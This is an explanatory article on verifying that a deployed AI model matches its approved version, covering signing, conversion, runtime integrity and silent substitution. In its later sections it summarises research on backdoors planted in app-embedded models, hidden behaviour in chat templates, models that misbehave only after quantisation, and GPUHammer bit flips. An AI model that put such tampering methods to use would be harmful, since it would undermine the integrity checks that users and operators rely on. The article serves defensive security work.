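# Checking that a deployed AI model matches its original, and estimating the damage when an AI SDK or product is replaced

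## What does it mean for a deployed model to match its original?

Organisations usually test an AI model in one place and use it in another. They install it on their own machines, build it into an app or device, or reach it through another company's service. Verifying a deployed model means showing that it is still the model that passed the tests.

Suppose a hospital approves an image classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine" after its radiologists run it on several thousand old scans and count the errors. Six months later, an inspector asks for proof that the same classifier is running. The engineers can show that the model file has not changed, which helps but is not enough. A software update may have altered how the program shrinks each scan before the model receives it, or someone may have raised the score at which a scan counts as urgent from 0.5 to 0.6. Either change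 could make some patients wait who would previously have been marked urgent, even though the model file is the same.

The *reference model* is the exact model and settings that an organisation tested and approved. The *deployed model* is the one that answers users. *Substitution* means serving a different or altered model under the reference model's name, deliberately or by mistake.

### The parts that determine an answer

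Training produces a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that turn an input into scores. The X-ray classifier's output depends mostly on its weights, the image preparation and the threshold, while a language model's output depends on more components.

A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses its weights to compute a score for every token that could come next. The software converts these scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The conversion depends on the *temperature*, T. Token i, with score s_i, has probability exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T). If there are two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring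 token, which is called greedy decoding.

Some services return the text along with each token's *log probability*, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. Log probabilities can reveal changes in the model that don't alter the text. For example, if a token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85, greedy decoding still picks it, but its log probability falls from −0.105 to −0.163.

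*Quantisation* stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and money. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation slightly changes nearly every weight.

*The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (Skelton, 2026), an article for the cloud company DigitalOcean, lists the parts that a single model name covers. The table is based on that list and adds the sampling settings.

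| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn an input into scores | The maker trains the model further |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens | A new version splits drug names differently |
| Chat template | Wraps the user's message in markers and fixed text | The operator keeps an outdated format |
| System prompt | Puts the operator's instructions before the user's message | A new line forbids medical advice |
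| Sampling settings | Govern the choice of each token | The temperature goes from 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Numerical precision | Sets the number of bits for weights and intermediate results | 8 bits replace 16 |
| Inference software and hardware | Carry out the arithmetic | A new processor adds numbers in another order |
| Routing | Sends each request to a server | A load-balancing change diverts some traffic |
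| Filters | Block or rewrite inputs and answers | The operator tightens moderation |

Most of these changes leave the weights file unchanged, and even quantisation can do so. In *DiFR*, a study of how to verify a model's outputs, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) produced several of their quantised test models with a single start-up option in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The option lowers the weights' precision as vLLM loads them, so the file on disk stays the same.

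The chat template, which few users ever see, can make a deployed model's answers differ from the original's. Karvonen and colleagues compared five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with their own copy. Two of the services used an earlier template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the distance between their answers and the reference. The template for Llama 3.2 writes the current date into the system prompt, so the model receives a different input every day. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that this alone made test runs that straddled midnight diverge by up to 37.6%, so they had to hold the date constant before measuring anything else.

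### Why one model can give different text

A shared service often returns different words when sent the same question twice, even at temperature 0, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, and the order of addition changes what they lose. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1 (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025). A language model computes its scores from very long sums, so changing the order of addition slightly changes the scores.

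A server can return different results for the same request because the batch containing it varies. The server groups requests that arrive together, and its low-level routines divide up their sums differently for a small group than for a large one. An identical batch would produce identical results, but a user cannot control how many other people are sending requests at that moment. A common earlier explanation was that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this mostly does not matter, since the usual operations of a language model do not depend on which core finishes first.

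The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, for 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

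Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes the random choice of tokens repeatable but does not remove the numerical differences (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Repeatable arithmetic is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, an overhead of about 61.5%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% after the developers of SGLang, another program for running models, built in the routines. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which one request that needs repeatable results forces all the other requests in its batch to use the slower arithmetic, and throughput falls by 56%. It proposes generating output quickly, checking it against a repeatable calculation and redoing whatever disagrees, so that only the requests that need repeatable results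 require the extra work. An operator has little reason to accept either the slowdown or the extra work if no customers ask for repeatability.

The problem returns when the hardware changes, because each type of GPU has its own routines. Cooper and colleagues ran three models of 3 to 8 billion weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, with greedy decoding and the same software. The text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and question set.

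The differences behind those percentages are small. A token changes only if rounding shifts the gap between the two highest scores by more than the gap itself. The gap is usually wide, but at about 1% of positions it was below 0.1, and changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.06. Longer answers are more likely to diverge. If each token has a probability p of changing, an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, which is 63% for p = 0.001 and L = 1,000. After the first changed token, the model is continuing a different text, so the two answers drift apart.

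The drift is sometimes harmful. Cooper and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues in which the same model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch configurations. Cooper and colleagues' remedy fixes the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. It removed the differences between GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, and in the twelfth, differences remained on 0.08% of problems. All three GPUs came from Nvidia, so it is still unknown whether the method works across manufacturers.

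### Three standards of sameness

"The same model" can mean at least three things, and a check is only useful if everyone knows which of them it tests.

The strictest standard is identical bits. A byte-for-byte copy of the hospital's approved file passes, and comparing hashes, which are short values computed from each file, is enough to confirm it. The same model at 8-bit precision fails. A file with the same weights but one edited comment in its header also fails, so this standard is stricter than matching behaviour requires. The standard can also apply to outputs, where the 1,000 answers about Feynman pass only with the repeatable routines.

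The next standard requires the same outputs within a numerical tolerance. The hospital might keep 200 scans with their scores from the approval tests and require every new score to be within 0.001 of the old one. A new graphics card that changes a score from 0.8731 to 0.8733 would pass, but a retrained classifier that returns 0.81 for the same scan would fail.

Choosing the tolerance is hard. Karvonen and colleagues treat a service as honest if only benign numerical noise separates its outputs from the specification, which covers the weights, precision, sampling settings and seed. They measure this noise by running the approved model on several trusted set-ups. For each token, they calculate how far the service's choice scores below the checker's own choice, using the checker's scores. This works well with Llama 3.1 8B. On both GPU types tested, the shortfall was practically zero for 99%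 of tokens in honest runs, whereas with 4-bit weights it exceeded 1.04 for 1% of tokens.

The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its weights, are less reassuring. The original model running on an A100 GPU had a shortfall of 0.61 at the same 99th percentile, while an 8-bit version on the newer H200, the type the checker used, had 0.41. A tolerance loose enough to accept the original model on an A100 would therefore also accept the 8-bit version on an H200. A checker who knows which type of GPU the model is running on can set a much tighter limit.

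The loosest standard asks only for the same distribution of outputs. It suits language models at temperatures above 0, which give varied answers by design. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write it as a hypothesis to test:

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for the prompts x that matter

Here x is a prompt, y is a possible answer, P_spec is the probability of that answer under the reference model, and P_actual is its probability under whatever the service is running. A service that uses a different random seed still passes, although hardly any of its answers match the reference word for word. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 makes it fail even if the weights are the same, because the change alters the probabilities of the answers.

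A deployed model can match its original on some prompts and differ on others. A hospital needs the two to match on the questions its staff ask, and a change that affects only poetry in Portuguese need not concern it. However, a test on one kind of prompt gives no assurance about the rest.

Taken literally, the equation almost never holds between two different machines, because rounding changes every probability slightly. With enough samples, a sensitive test would reject an honest provider. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found that a reputable provider's outputs could be far from the reference for nominally the same model, which they attributed to differences in inference software. The equation therefore also needs a tolerance, and someone has to decide how large a difference is worth acting on.

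For the hospital, "the same classifier" can sensibly mean meeting two of these standards. The files and settings match bit for bit, and the scores match within a tolerance. A classifier with no random step gives one score per scan, so there is no spread of answers to compare.

### How a mismatch arises, and who can see it

Error is the best-documented cause. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how errors degraded the company's service for several weeks. From 5 August 2025, some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model were sent to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but after a routine load-balancing change it reached 16% in the worst hour. In the notation above, the service in that hour was a mixture, 0.84 × P_spec + 0.16 × P_alt, where P_alt stands for the long-input servers. Individual users could have a much larger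 share of their requests misrouted, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. In the same weeks, a misconfiguration made Thai and Chinese characters appear in answers to English questions, and a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Outsiders can't verify this, but the company's account is detailed and unflattering, and in it Anthropic admits that its own evaluations missed what users were noticing.

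A deployed model can change without notice even when nothing malfunctions. Skelton points out that some model names are aliases for whatever version is current. A dated name fixes the version, but the system prompt and the filters around it can still change. Such changes are certainly possible, but Skelton offers little evidence of how often they happen, and his employer sells model hosting.

Cai and colleagues note that a provider may also serve a smaller or quantised model under the advertised name to save money, or reroute requests to another variant when the right one is overloaded. Finally, an attacker who gains control of a machine, a download or an update can alter the model or the software around it.

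Outputs alone rarely show why a deployed model differs from its original. An 8-bit model gives the same answers whether an engineer selected it by mistake or a manager wanted to save money, so investigators need logs, contracts and interviews to establish intent.

A checker's access also affects what they can establish. Someone who holds the files can compare them bit by bit, but this doesn't show which file the machine has loaded. Someone with access to the running machine can inspect its settings and the software in memory, and some processors can sign a statement about the software they have loaded. Customers of a remote service usually have neither kind of access. If the service returns log probabilities, they can check whether the numbers match within a tolerance. If it returns only text, they can't rely on exact matches and have to compare distributions of outputs, which takes many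 more samples. Across 100 prompts, Cai and colleagues found no exact matches between a commercial service's greedy answers and those of their own copy of the model.

Providers can also withhold log probabilities. When Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 providers in March 2025, seven returned at least some log probabilities and four returned none. Any direct comparison also requires a copy of the reference model, which customers of a closed model do not have. Log probabilities are useful even when nobody suspects substitution, because they allow a finer analysis of numerical noise than the generated text does (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026).

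### From the model to the product

Users don't interact with a model directly. In the hospital's case, a scan passes through several layers to reach the model, and the score passes back through them.

| Layer | In the hospital | What a change there can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Product: the complete app, device or service, including the layers below | The X-ray viewer that the radiologist opens | The display, the urgency threshold, updates |
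| Software development kit (SDK): a library and its tools that developers build into their own software | The library in the viewer that prepares the scan and runs the model or calls a remote one | Image preparation, settings, the destination of the data |
| Gateway: a server that forwards requests to one or more models | Present only if the model runs elsewhere | Routing, system prompts, filters |
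| Model | The classifier's weights and the settings that belong to them | The scores |

Even a perfect check of the bottom row doesn't verify the other three. In a *replacement*, an attacker swaps the genuine SDK for a different one and doesn't need to change the classifier. The approved model still produces the approved scores, and its file still has the right hash, but the new SDK can copy patients' scans to a stranger or change "urgent" to "routine" before the radiologist sees the result.

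## What does a check of the model's files prove?

A file check can prove that the files on a disk are byte-for-byte identical to the ones a person or organisation signed. This is the strictest of the three standards of sameness, and it is easy to test because the checker needs only a signed list of hashes, not a second copy of the model. But the proof no longer applies once someone converts the model to another format.

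### From three files to one signature

Suppose the hospital also approves a small language model that summarises radiologists' reports. It consists of a weights file, a tokenizer file and a configuration file. The engineers first hash each file with a function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit hash. Flipping one bit of a 14-gigabyte weights file changes about half of the hash's bits. An accidental change has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving the hash unchanged, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given file.

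The engineers then write the file names and hashes into a list called the manifest and sign it with a secret key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing one manifest for the whole model. If each file were signed separately, a model could contain the tokenizer from one release and the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid.

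Only the holder of the secret key can make a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The public key should reach the server by a different route from the model. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the download site can replace the model, the signature and the key together. Under the instructions in Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the company's certificate, which contains the public key, from the same catalogue service that offers the models. A cautious customer would download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep a copy.

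Before loading the model, the server verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The table uses invented, shortened hashes to show what the server would find in six cases.

| What happened on the server | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All three hashes match |
| One bit of the weights file flipped | The manifest lists 9f2c…, but the server computes 41d8… |
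| Someone added a fourth file | The folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list |
| The tokenizer file went missing | The manifest lists a file that the folder doesn't contain |
| Someone altered the weights and corrected the manifest | The hashes match, but the signature doesn't fit the manifest |
| Someone did the same and signed the manifest with another key | The signature fits the manifest, but not the hospital's public key |

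The fourth file matters because the software that loads the model may pick it up. Some checkers don't look for extra files, since CoSAI also lets users verify only the parts they need. That suits a download that offers the same model in several formats, but a server should reject any file its manifest doesn't list. Even a strict tool can skip some files. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a widely used signing package, the package ignores files belonging to the version-control system Git by default.

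A missing signature should also stop the model from loading. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. A server that treats an unsigned model as unverified but still runs it gives no protection.

### Who made the signature?

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format standardises these steps. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and the format followed in June. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), OMS stores the signature in a separate file, so publishers can sign a model of any format without altering it. That file also holds the signed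 list of paths and hashes and the material needed to verify the signature, such as a certificate.

A publisher can make an OMS signature with an ordinary key that it keeps for years, or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service that ties each signature to a login. Sigstore's software creates a new pair of keys on the signer's computer. It sends the public key to the service's certificate authority, with proof that the signer has logged in to, for example, a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The authority checks the proof and issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to that account. The software then signs the manifest, deletes the secret key and records the hash, the signature and the certificate in a public log whose entries are never removed.

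The checker has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can also open an account and sign the files. The model-signing package therefore has no default identity for verification, and the user must supply both the account name and the login provider.

The log makes misuse visible, but only if somebody reads it. Without a log, a thief could sign a malicious model in the hospital's name and show it to a single victim, and the hospital might never find out. With Sigstore, the verifying software requires proof that the signature is in the log, so the thief has to leave a public record. Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends that signers monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity and protect their accounts with two-factor authentication. Two-factor authentication matters because, according to Sigstore's *Security model*, the certificate authority accepts a valid login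 as sufficient proof of identity, so an attacker who takes over the account can produce signatures that pass verification.

Anyone can also see in a public log that an organisation has signed something, and when. A hospital that wants to keep its internal models private can run its own Sigstore service or sign with an ordinary key.

### Who signs models?

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and says it was the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs its Granite models, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. Google tested Sigstore signatures on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, and OpenSSF presents the test as a blueprint for other hubs.

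In the last broad count, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits, meaning signed records of changes, in 132 (0.21%) of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Outsiders had trouble checking even those, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys (*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, 2024). The figure is weak evidence of current practice, because it is old and because a signed commit differs from an OMS signature. No comparable count for 2025 or 2026 seems to exist.

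It is even harder to tell how many users verify the signatures. Kliukovkin reports that enforcing signature checks in the systems that serve models is still a manual step. Nvidia's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums, but Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* leaves the signature check to the customer. Customers who skip it could miss a forged file, because a checksum from the same source as the file only detects a damaged download.

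### When the approved model has to be converted

Suppose the hospital wants its summarising model to run on ward tablets, which have too little memory for the original. Its engineers quantise the weights to about 4 bits each and export them to a format the tablets can read, which changes every hash. The signature on the original is still valid, but it doesn't cover the converted file that the tablets load.

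The simplest solution is to convert the model before approving it. If the engineers run the approval tests on the converted file and sign that file, it becomes the reference model and the ordinary check works again. This fails when somebody else does the converting, which is common with public models. For example, the maker signs the full-precision weights, a volunteer publishes a smaller version, and the hospital downloads the volunteer's file. The volunteer's signature would prove who published the file but not that the conversion was faithful, because a dishonest volunteer could also sign a doctored one.

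One remedy is a reproducible conversion, in which the hospital repeats the conversion from the signed original and compares hashes. If the hashes match, it doesn't need to trust the volunteer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested how often this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file for use on ordinary computers. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment (the conversion program's compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), and only 19 named the program's release.

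The score was 0 out of 198 because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its own. In up to 148 of the repositories, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so only the build record was missing. Liu and Tsai therefore tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by a single publisher. Using only the published description, they reproduced one. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight on an ordinary x86 processor.

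The first missing detail was the precision of each group of weights. The description gave a single name for the level of precision, but the publisher had stored some groups more precisely than that name implies. The second missing detail was a compiler setting that decides whether the processor computes a × b + c in one step or two. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, the two-step method rounds 1.23 × 1.24 to 1.53, then subtracts 1.52 to get 0.01. The one-step method subtracts 1.52 from the exact product, 1.5252, and gets 0.0052.

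The format divides weights into blocks and gives each block a scale, so that every weight is roughly the scale times a small whole number. The conversion program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy. When two scales are almost equally good, even such a small rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the bytes it writes for the block.

Fixing the compiler setting made each of the four conversion types that Liu and Tsai compared produce identical output on two kinds of processor. The setting barely affected quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the program that performs these conversions, still did not use the setting by default.

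The eighth file, from an older release, matched none of the six configurations tried. On an ARM processor only five of the eight matched, although two of the three failures contained the same numbers written in different bytes. Many conversions also depend on calibration statistics, which show which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched the originals. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but the differences changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights). Publishers therefore have to release the statistics file itself, since nobody can count on recreating it. The trial covered only llama.cpp on ordinary processors, not conversion tools that run on GPUs.

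Repeating only part of the conversion saves time but can miss changes. If an attacker altered m of a file's N blocks and the checker rebuilds k blocks chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one altered block is about 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ. Rebuilding a tenth of the file has a 65% chance of detecting tampering if ten blocks were altered, but only a 10% chance if one was. An honest rebuild on a different processor changed 0.22% of the weights in one 4-bit model, but accepting near matches to allow for such differences is risky. Liu and Tsai showed that deliberate edits small enough to pass as rounding could still change an answer.

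### A signed record of the conversion

The other remedy is a signed record that links the input, the tool and the output. CoSAI calls this a provenance claim, in which a named party states that it made model X by process P from inputs I. For the tablet model, the record would need at least the following.

| Item | Entry for the tablet model |
|---|---|
| Input | Hash of the approved full-precision weights |
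| Recipe | Precision of every group of weights |
| Calibration | Hash of the exact statistics file |
| Tool | Release of the conversion program, compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings |
| Other parts | Hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and configuration |
| Output | Hash of the file that the tablets load |

By itself, such a record is only a claim by whoever made it. The hospital can hold that party responsible, and CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to stop trusting them. If the conversion is also reproducible, anyone can repeat it to test the claim. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent parties repeat conversions and publish the results in a public log that a hospital could consult instead of repeating the conversion itself.

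SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, has general fields that could hold the calibration hash and the build settings, but Liu and Tsai found that no specification they examined requires both. A record written by an automated build service is safer than an engineer's notes, and Sigstore maintains a separate project that produces such records for models on GitHub and Google Cloud. If a conversion cannot be repeated exactly, hardware attestation, which a later section explains, could provide evidence of which tool and inputs were used.

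Many organisations fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's output without changing the base model's file. A record then has to cover both files and their combination, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that the number of combinations grows quickly. Five base models and twenty adapters make a hundred pairs. The hospital could sign each file once, then sign a short manifest for each pair it has tested.

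### Testing the converted model

A faithful conversion can still produce a worse model. The hospital approved the original based on its test results, which may not hold for a version with less precise weights. Liu and Tsai cite a concurrent study that ran 327 GGUF files and found silent defects in official builds. A valid signature on one of those builds would only have confirmed that the publisher released the file with the defect already in it.

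The engineers should therefore repeat the approval tests on the converted file, using the tablet's own software, and compare the two models' results case by case, because models with the same total score can make different errors. Suppose the hospital also converts its X-ray classifier, and both versions sort 950 of 1,000 scans correctly. The converted version might have corrected 20 of the old errors and made 20 new ones. If most of the new errors are urgent scans marked as routine, the hospital should reject the conversion even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

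Testing the converted file also matters for security. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantisation. Tests on the original would miss this, and so would repeating the conversion, because nobody has tampered with the conversion and the rebuilt file matches exactly. Tests on the converted model may catch the problem, but only if they include the kind of input that triggers it, so the hospital also has to consider where the original weights came from.

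### What a valid signature can hide

A thief who steals the signing key can approve any model in the hospital's name. CoSAI calls this the main weakness of long-lived keys and points to short-lived certificates as the emerging alternative. An organisation that needs a permanent key can keep it in a hardware device that signs without revealing the key. The model-signing package supports such devices. The organisation also needs a way to make every server reject signatures from a stolen key. Stolen publishing credentials cause similar problems, which the section on replaced SDKs covers.

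A bad model can also have a genuine signature. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. An insider might alter the model after training but before anyone signs it. To detect this, CoSAI proposes signing the model when training ends and again at publication, because a change in between would produce two different hashes. Publishers can also sign their test results together with the model's hash, which at least prevents anyone from attaching good results to a different model.

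The files may change after the check. Kliukovkin describes this gap in his proposal for KServe, an open-source platform that runs models on clusters of servers. Under the proposal, KServe verifies a model once, after downloading it, and another program with access to the same folder could alter the files before the model loads. If the model program later restarts by itself, it reads the folder again without a new check. Making the folder read-only narrows the gap. Hashing the data as the program reads it into memory is a stronger remedy, because the program then uses the same bytes it checked. Checking for later changes in memory requires the methods in the next section.

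Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140-gigabyte model during its download added less than 0.1% to the download time, whereas hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. His test disk was slow, at 125 mebibytes per second, so one processor core could easily hash the data as fast as it arrived. On a much faster disk, hashing could become the bottleneck.

A basic signature check can't detect a rollback, in which an attacker puts back an old signed version. Suppose version 5 of the summarising model sometimes dropped the word "no" from "no sign of fracture", and version 6 fixed it. An attacker can restore version 5 without a signing key because the hospital already signed it. The usual defence is to include a version number in the manifest. The server stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. It must keep that number in protected storage so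 that an attacker can't reset it. If the hospital itself needs to return to version 5, it can sign the old files again as version 7.

A counter doesn't help if an attacker blocks a server's updates, so that it never receives notice of version 6. To guard against this, the manifest needs an expiry date, after which the server requires a fresh signature. Support for these measures is incomplete. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed the model's version among the details they hoped to add to OMS, and Kliukovkin's proposal leaves rollback protection as an open question.

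For a hospital with one approved model, pinning is simpler. The server stores the hash of the approved manifest in its own configuration and rejects any other manifest. This blocks old versions, as well as a different model with a valid signature from the same publisher. However, somebody has to change the stored hash at every update, and anyone who can edit the server's configuration can defeat the check.

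Settings outside the manifest remain unprotected, such as an urgency threshold that the X-ray viewer reads from a database or a start-up option that quantises the model as it loads. The hospital can put these settings in a signed configuration file, but the software must then read them only from that file.

According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), organisations commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but leave templates and other supporting files open to later changes. Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in a chat template without changing the weights. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it each time the model runs closes this gap.

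A check can detect changes to a template inside the model file only if it covers the entire file. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights when they repeated conversions, because the conversion program writes local file paths into the section that also holds the template. That was reasonable for studying arithmetic, but a hospital using the same method would have to compare the template separately. Otherwise, an altered template could go unnoticed even if the weights matched exactly.

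## How can a model be checked while it runs on a device or server?

The hospital's ward tablets loaded a correctly signed summarising model when the engineers set them up. Since then, an update may have replaced the file, an intruder may have edited it, or a fault may have changed the copy in memory. To detect such changes, the hospital has to repeat its checks while the tablets are in use, and it needs a reason to trust the results.

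### Protections built into phones and tablets

A developer's signature on an app covers everything in the package, including any model, and the device verifies the signature before installing the app. An attacker who swaps the model inside an Android app has to sign the package again with a different key. Android will not install the re-signed app as an update to the genuine one, so the attacker must persuade someone to install it as a new app.

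Secure boot protects the operating system that the model runs on. The device's first program sits in read-only memory and uses the manufacturer's public key to verify the next program before starting it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and, on many devices, its read-only system files. The manufacturer can replace those files through signed over-the-air updates, which the device verifies before installing.

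App attestation lets a developer's server check whether a request comes from the genuine app on an unmodified device. The server sends a random number, and the phone maker or app store returns a signed verdict that includes the number. MacDonald (2026) describes how this worked in SafetyNet, an Android service that Google ended in January 2025 and replaced with Play Integrity. A component separate from the app performed the checks, Google's servers signed the result, and the developer's server was supposed to verify it. Some developers verified it on the phone instead, which left their apps open to bypasses.

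| Mechanism | What it covers | Does it cover a model that the app downloads later? |
|---|---|---|
| Code signing | The app package, at installation | No |
| Secure boot | The operating system and its read-only files, at start-up | No |
| Signed over-the-air update | The update package, before installation | Only if the model is in that package |
| App attestation | The app and the state of the device, when the server asks | Only indirectly |

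The indirect route works if the genuine app hashes the downloaded model and sends the hash with its request. The hash can then be trusted because the attestation shows that the app is genuine. More simply, the app can contain the hospital's public key and reject any downloaded model without a valid signature. Either way, the developer has to write the check, because none of the four mechanisms provides it.

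Even for models from the device's own manufacturer, an attacker's ability to change a model can depend on where it is stored. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 models and weight files from Apple's system images and devices. Some of Apple's models are stored on a sealed system volume, which the device verifies at start-up, and change only with the operating system. Others arrive separately, and the seal doesn't cover those that the device downloads on demand. In the paper's threat model, an attacker with full control of a running iPhone can write to folders outside the sealed volume, but can't write to the volume itself without also defeating the boot process.

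On a virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weights of a model that predicts the user's interactions. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. They saw no check of the weights when the model was used. Because the model was inside the sealed volume, they had to use a jailbroken device, one without the manufacturer's usual restrictions. The experiment shows that little prevents such a change once the seal is gone, but it doesn't show how hard the seal is to break on an ordinary phone.

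Eleven of the collected Apple models allow retraining on the device, so their weights can change legitimately. Checking them against a fixed hash would raise a false alarm after every retraining. The device would have to record a new hash each time and protect that record as carefully as the model.

### Replacing the model inside an app

Most of the evidence about ordinary apps comes from Android. *DeepPayload* (2021), an early study, searched 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. An automated tool extracted each model, added hidden behaviour triggered by a particular object in the camera's view, and put the model back. The altered version ran without crashing for 54 of the 116 apps (46.6%). Of the 62 failures, 34 came from apps that resist repackaging, for example by checking their own signature. The other 28 were due to limits of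 the tool, such as unfamiliar file formats. The study did not measure how easily an attacker could get an altered app onto someone else's phone.

On five standard image classifiers, the hidden behaviour lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and added less than 2 milliseconds per image, changes that few users would notice.

The method added parts to each model, so comparing the model's structure with the original's would reveal the change. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) extracted 89 models from a collection of 38,387 apps and planted hidden behaviour without changing the structure. Their average success rate was 12.5% higher than the older method's. A checker therefore has to compare the weights as well as the structure. The newest study of this kind, *MalModel* by Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports successful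 attacks on 41% of apps with on-device models. The studies used different apps and methods, so the percentages don't form a trend. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) points out that compiling a model for phones doesn't prevent tampering either.

An app can check its own model using MMGuard, a tool described in *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones. MMGuard makes the app hash its model at start-up and stop if the hash is wrong. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and lengthened initialisation by 50% to 69%, or 449 milliseconds on average. That delay is tolerable for an app that starts once a day. The greater weakness is that the check runs inside the app, so someone who can alter the app to load another model can also remove the check.

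Huang and colleagues consider changing a model a comparatively practical attack because attackers can do it on their own devices, in their own time. The most likely danger for the hospital is therefore an altered copy of an app from outside. The hospital can reduce this risk by allowing its tablets to install apps only from a catalogue it manages.

### How a changed bit can ruin a model

The file on disk can be intact while the copy in memory is not. A 16-bit weight typically has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its fraction. Its value, except for a few special cases, is

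(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

where s, e and f are the numbers in the three fields. A weight of 0.05 has e = 10, which is 01010 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips from 0 to 1, e becomes 26 and the weight grows 65,536-fold, to about 3,276. Every sum that includes this weight is then likely to be far too large or too small, and the error spreads through the later layers. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight goes from 0.04999 to 0.05002, which hardly matters.

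In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that one user of a shared graphics card can cause such flips in another user's model. They tested five image classifiers with 16-bit weights on an Nvidia RTX A6000 with error correction switched off. A single flip in the top exponent bit cut the average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, while flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, but for one such flip, eight attempts were enough to reach an average loss of more than 99% of the original accuracy. They found no flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

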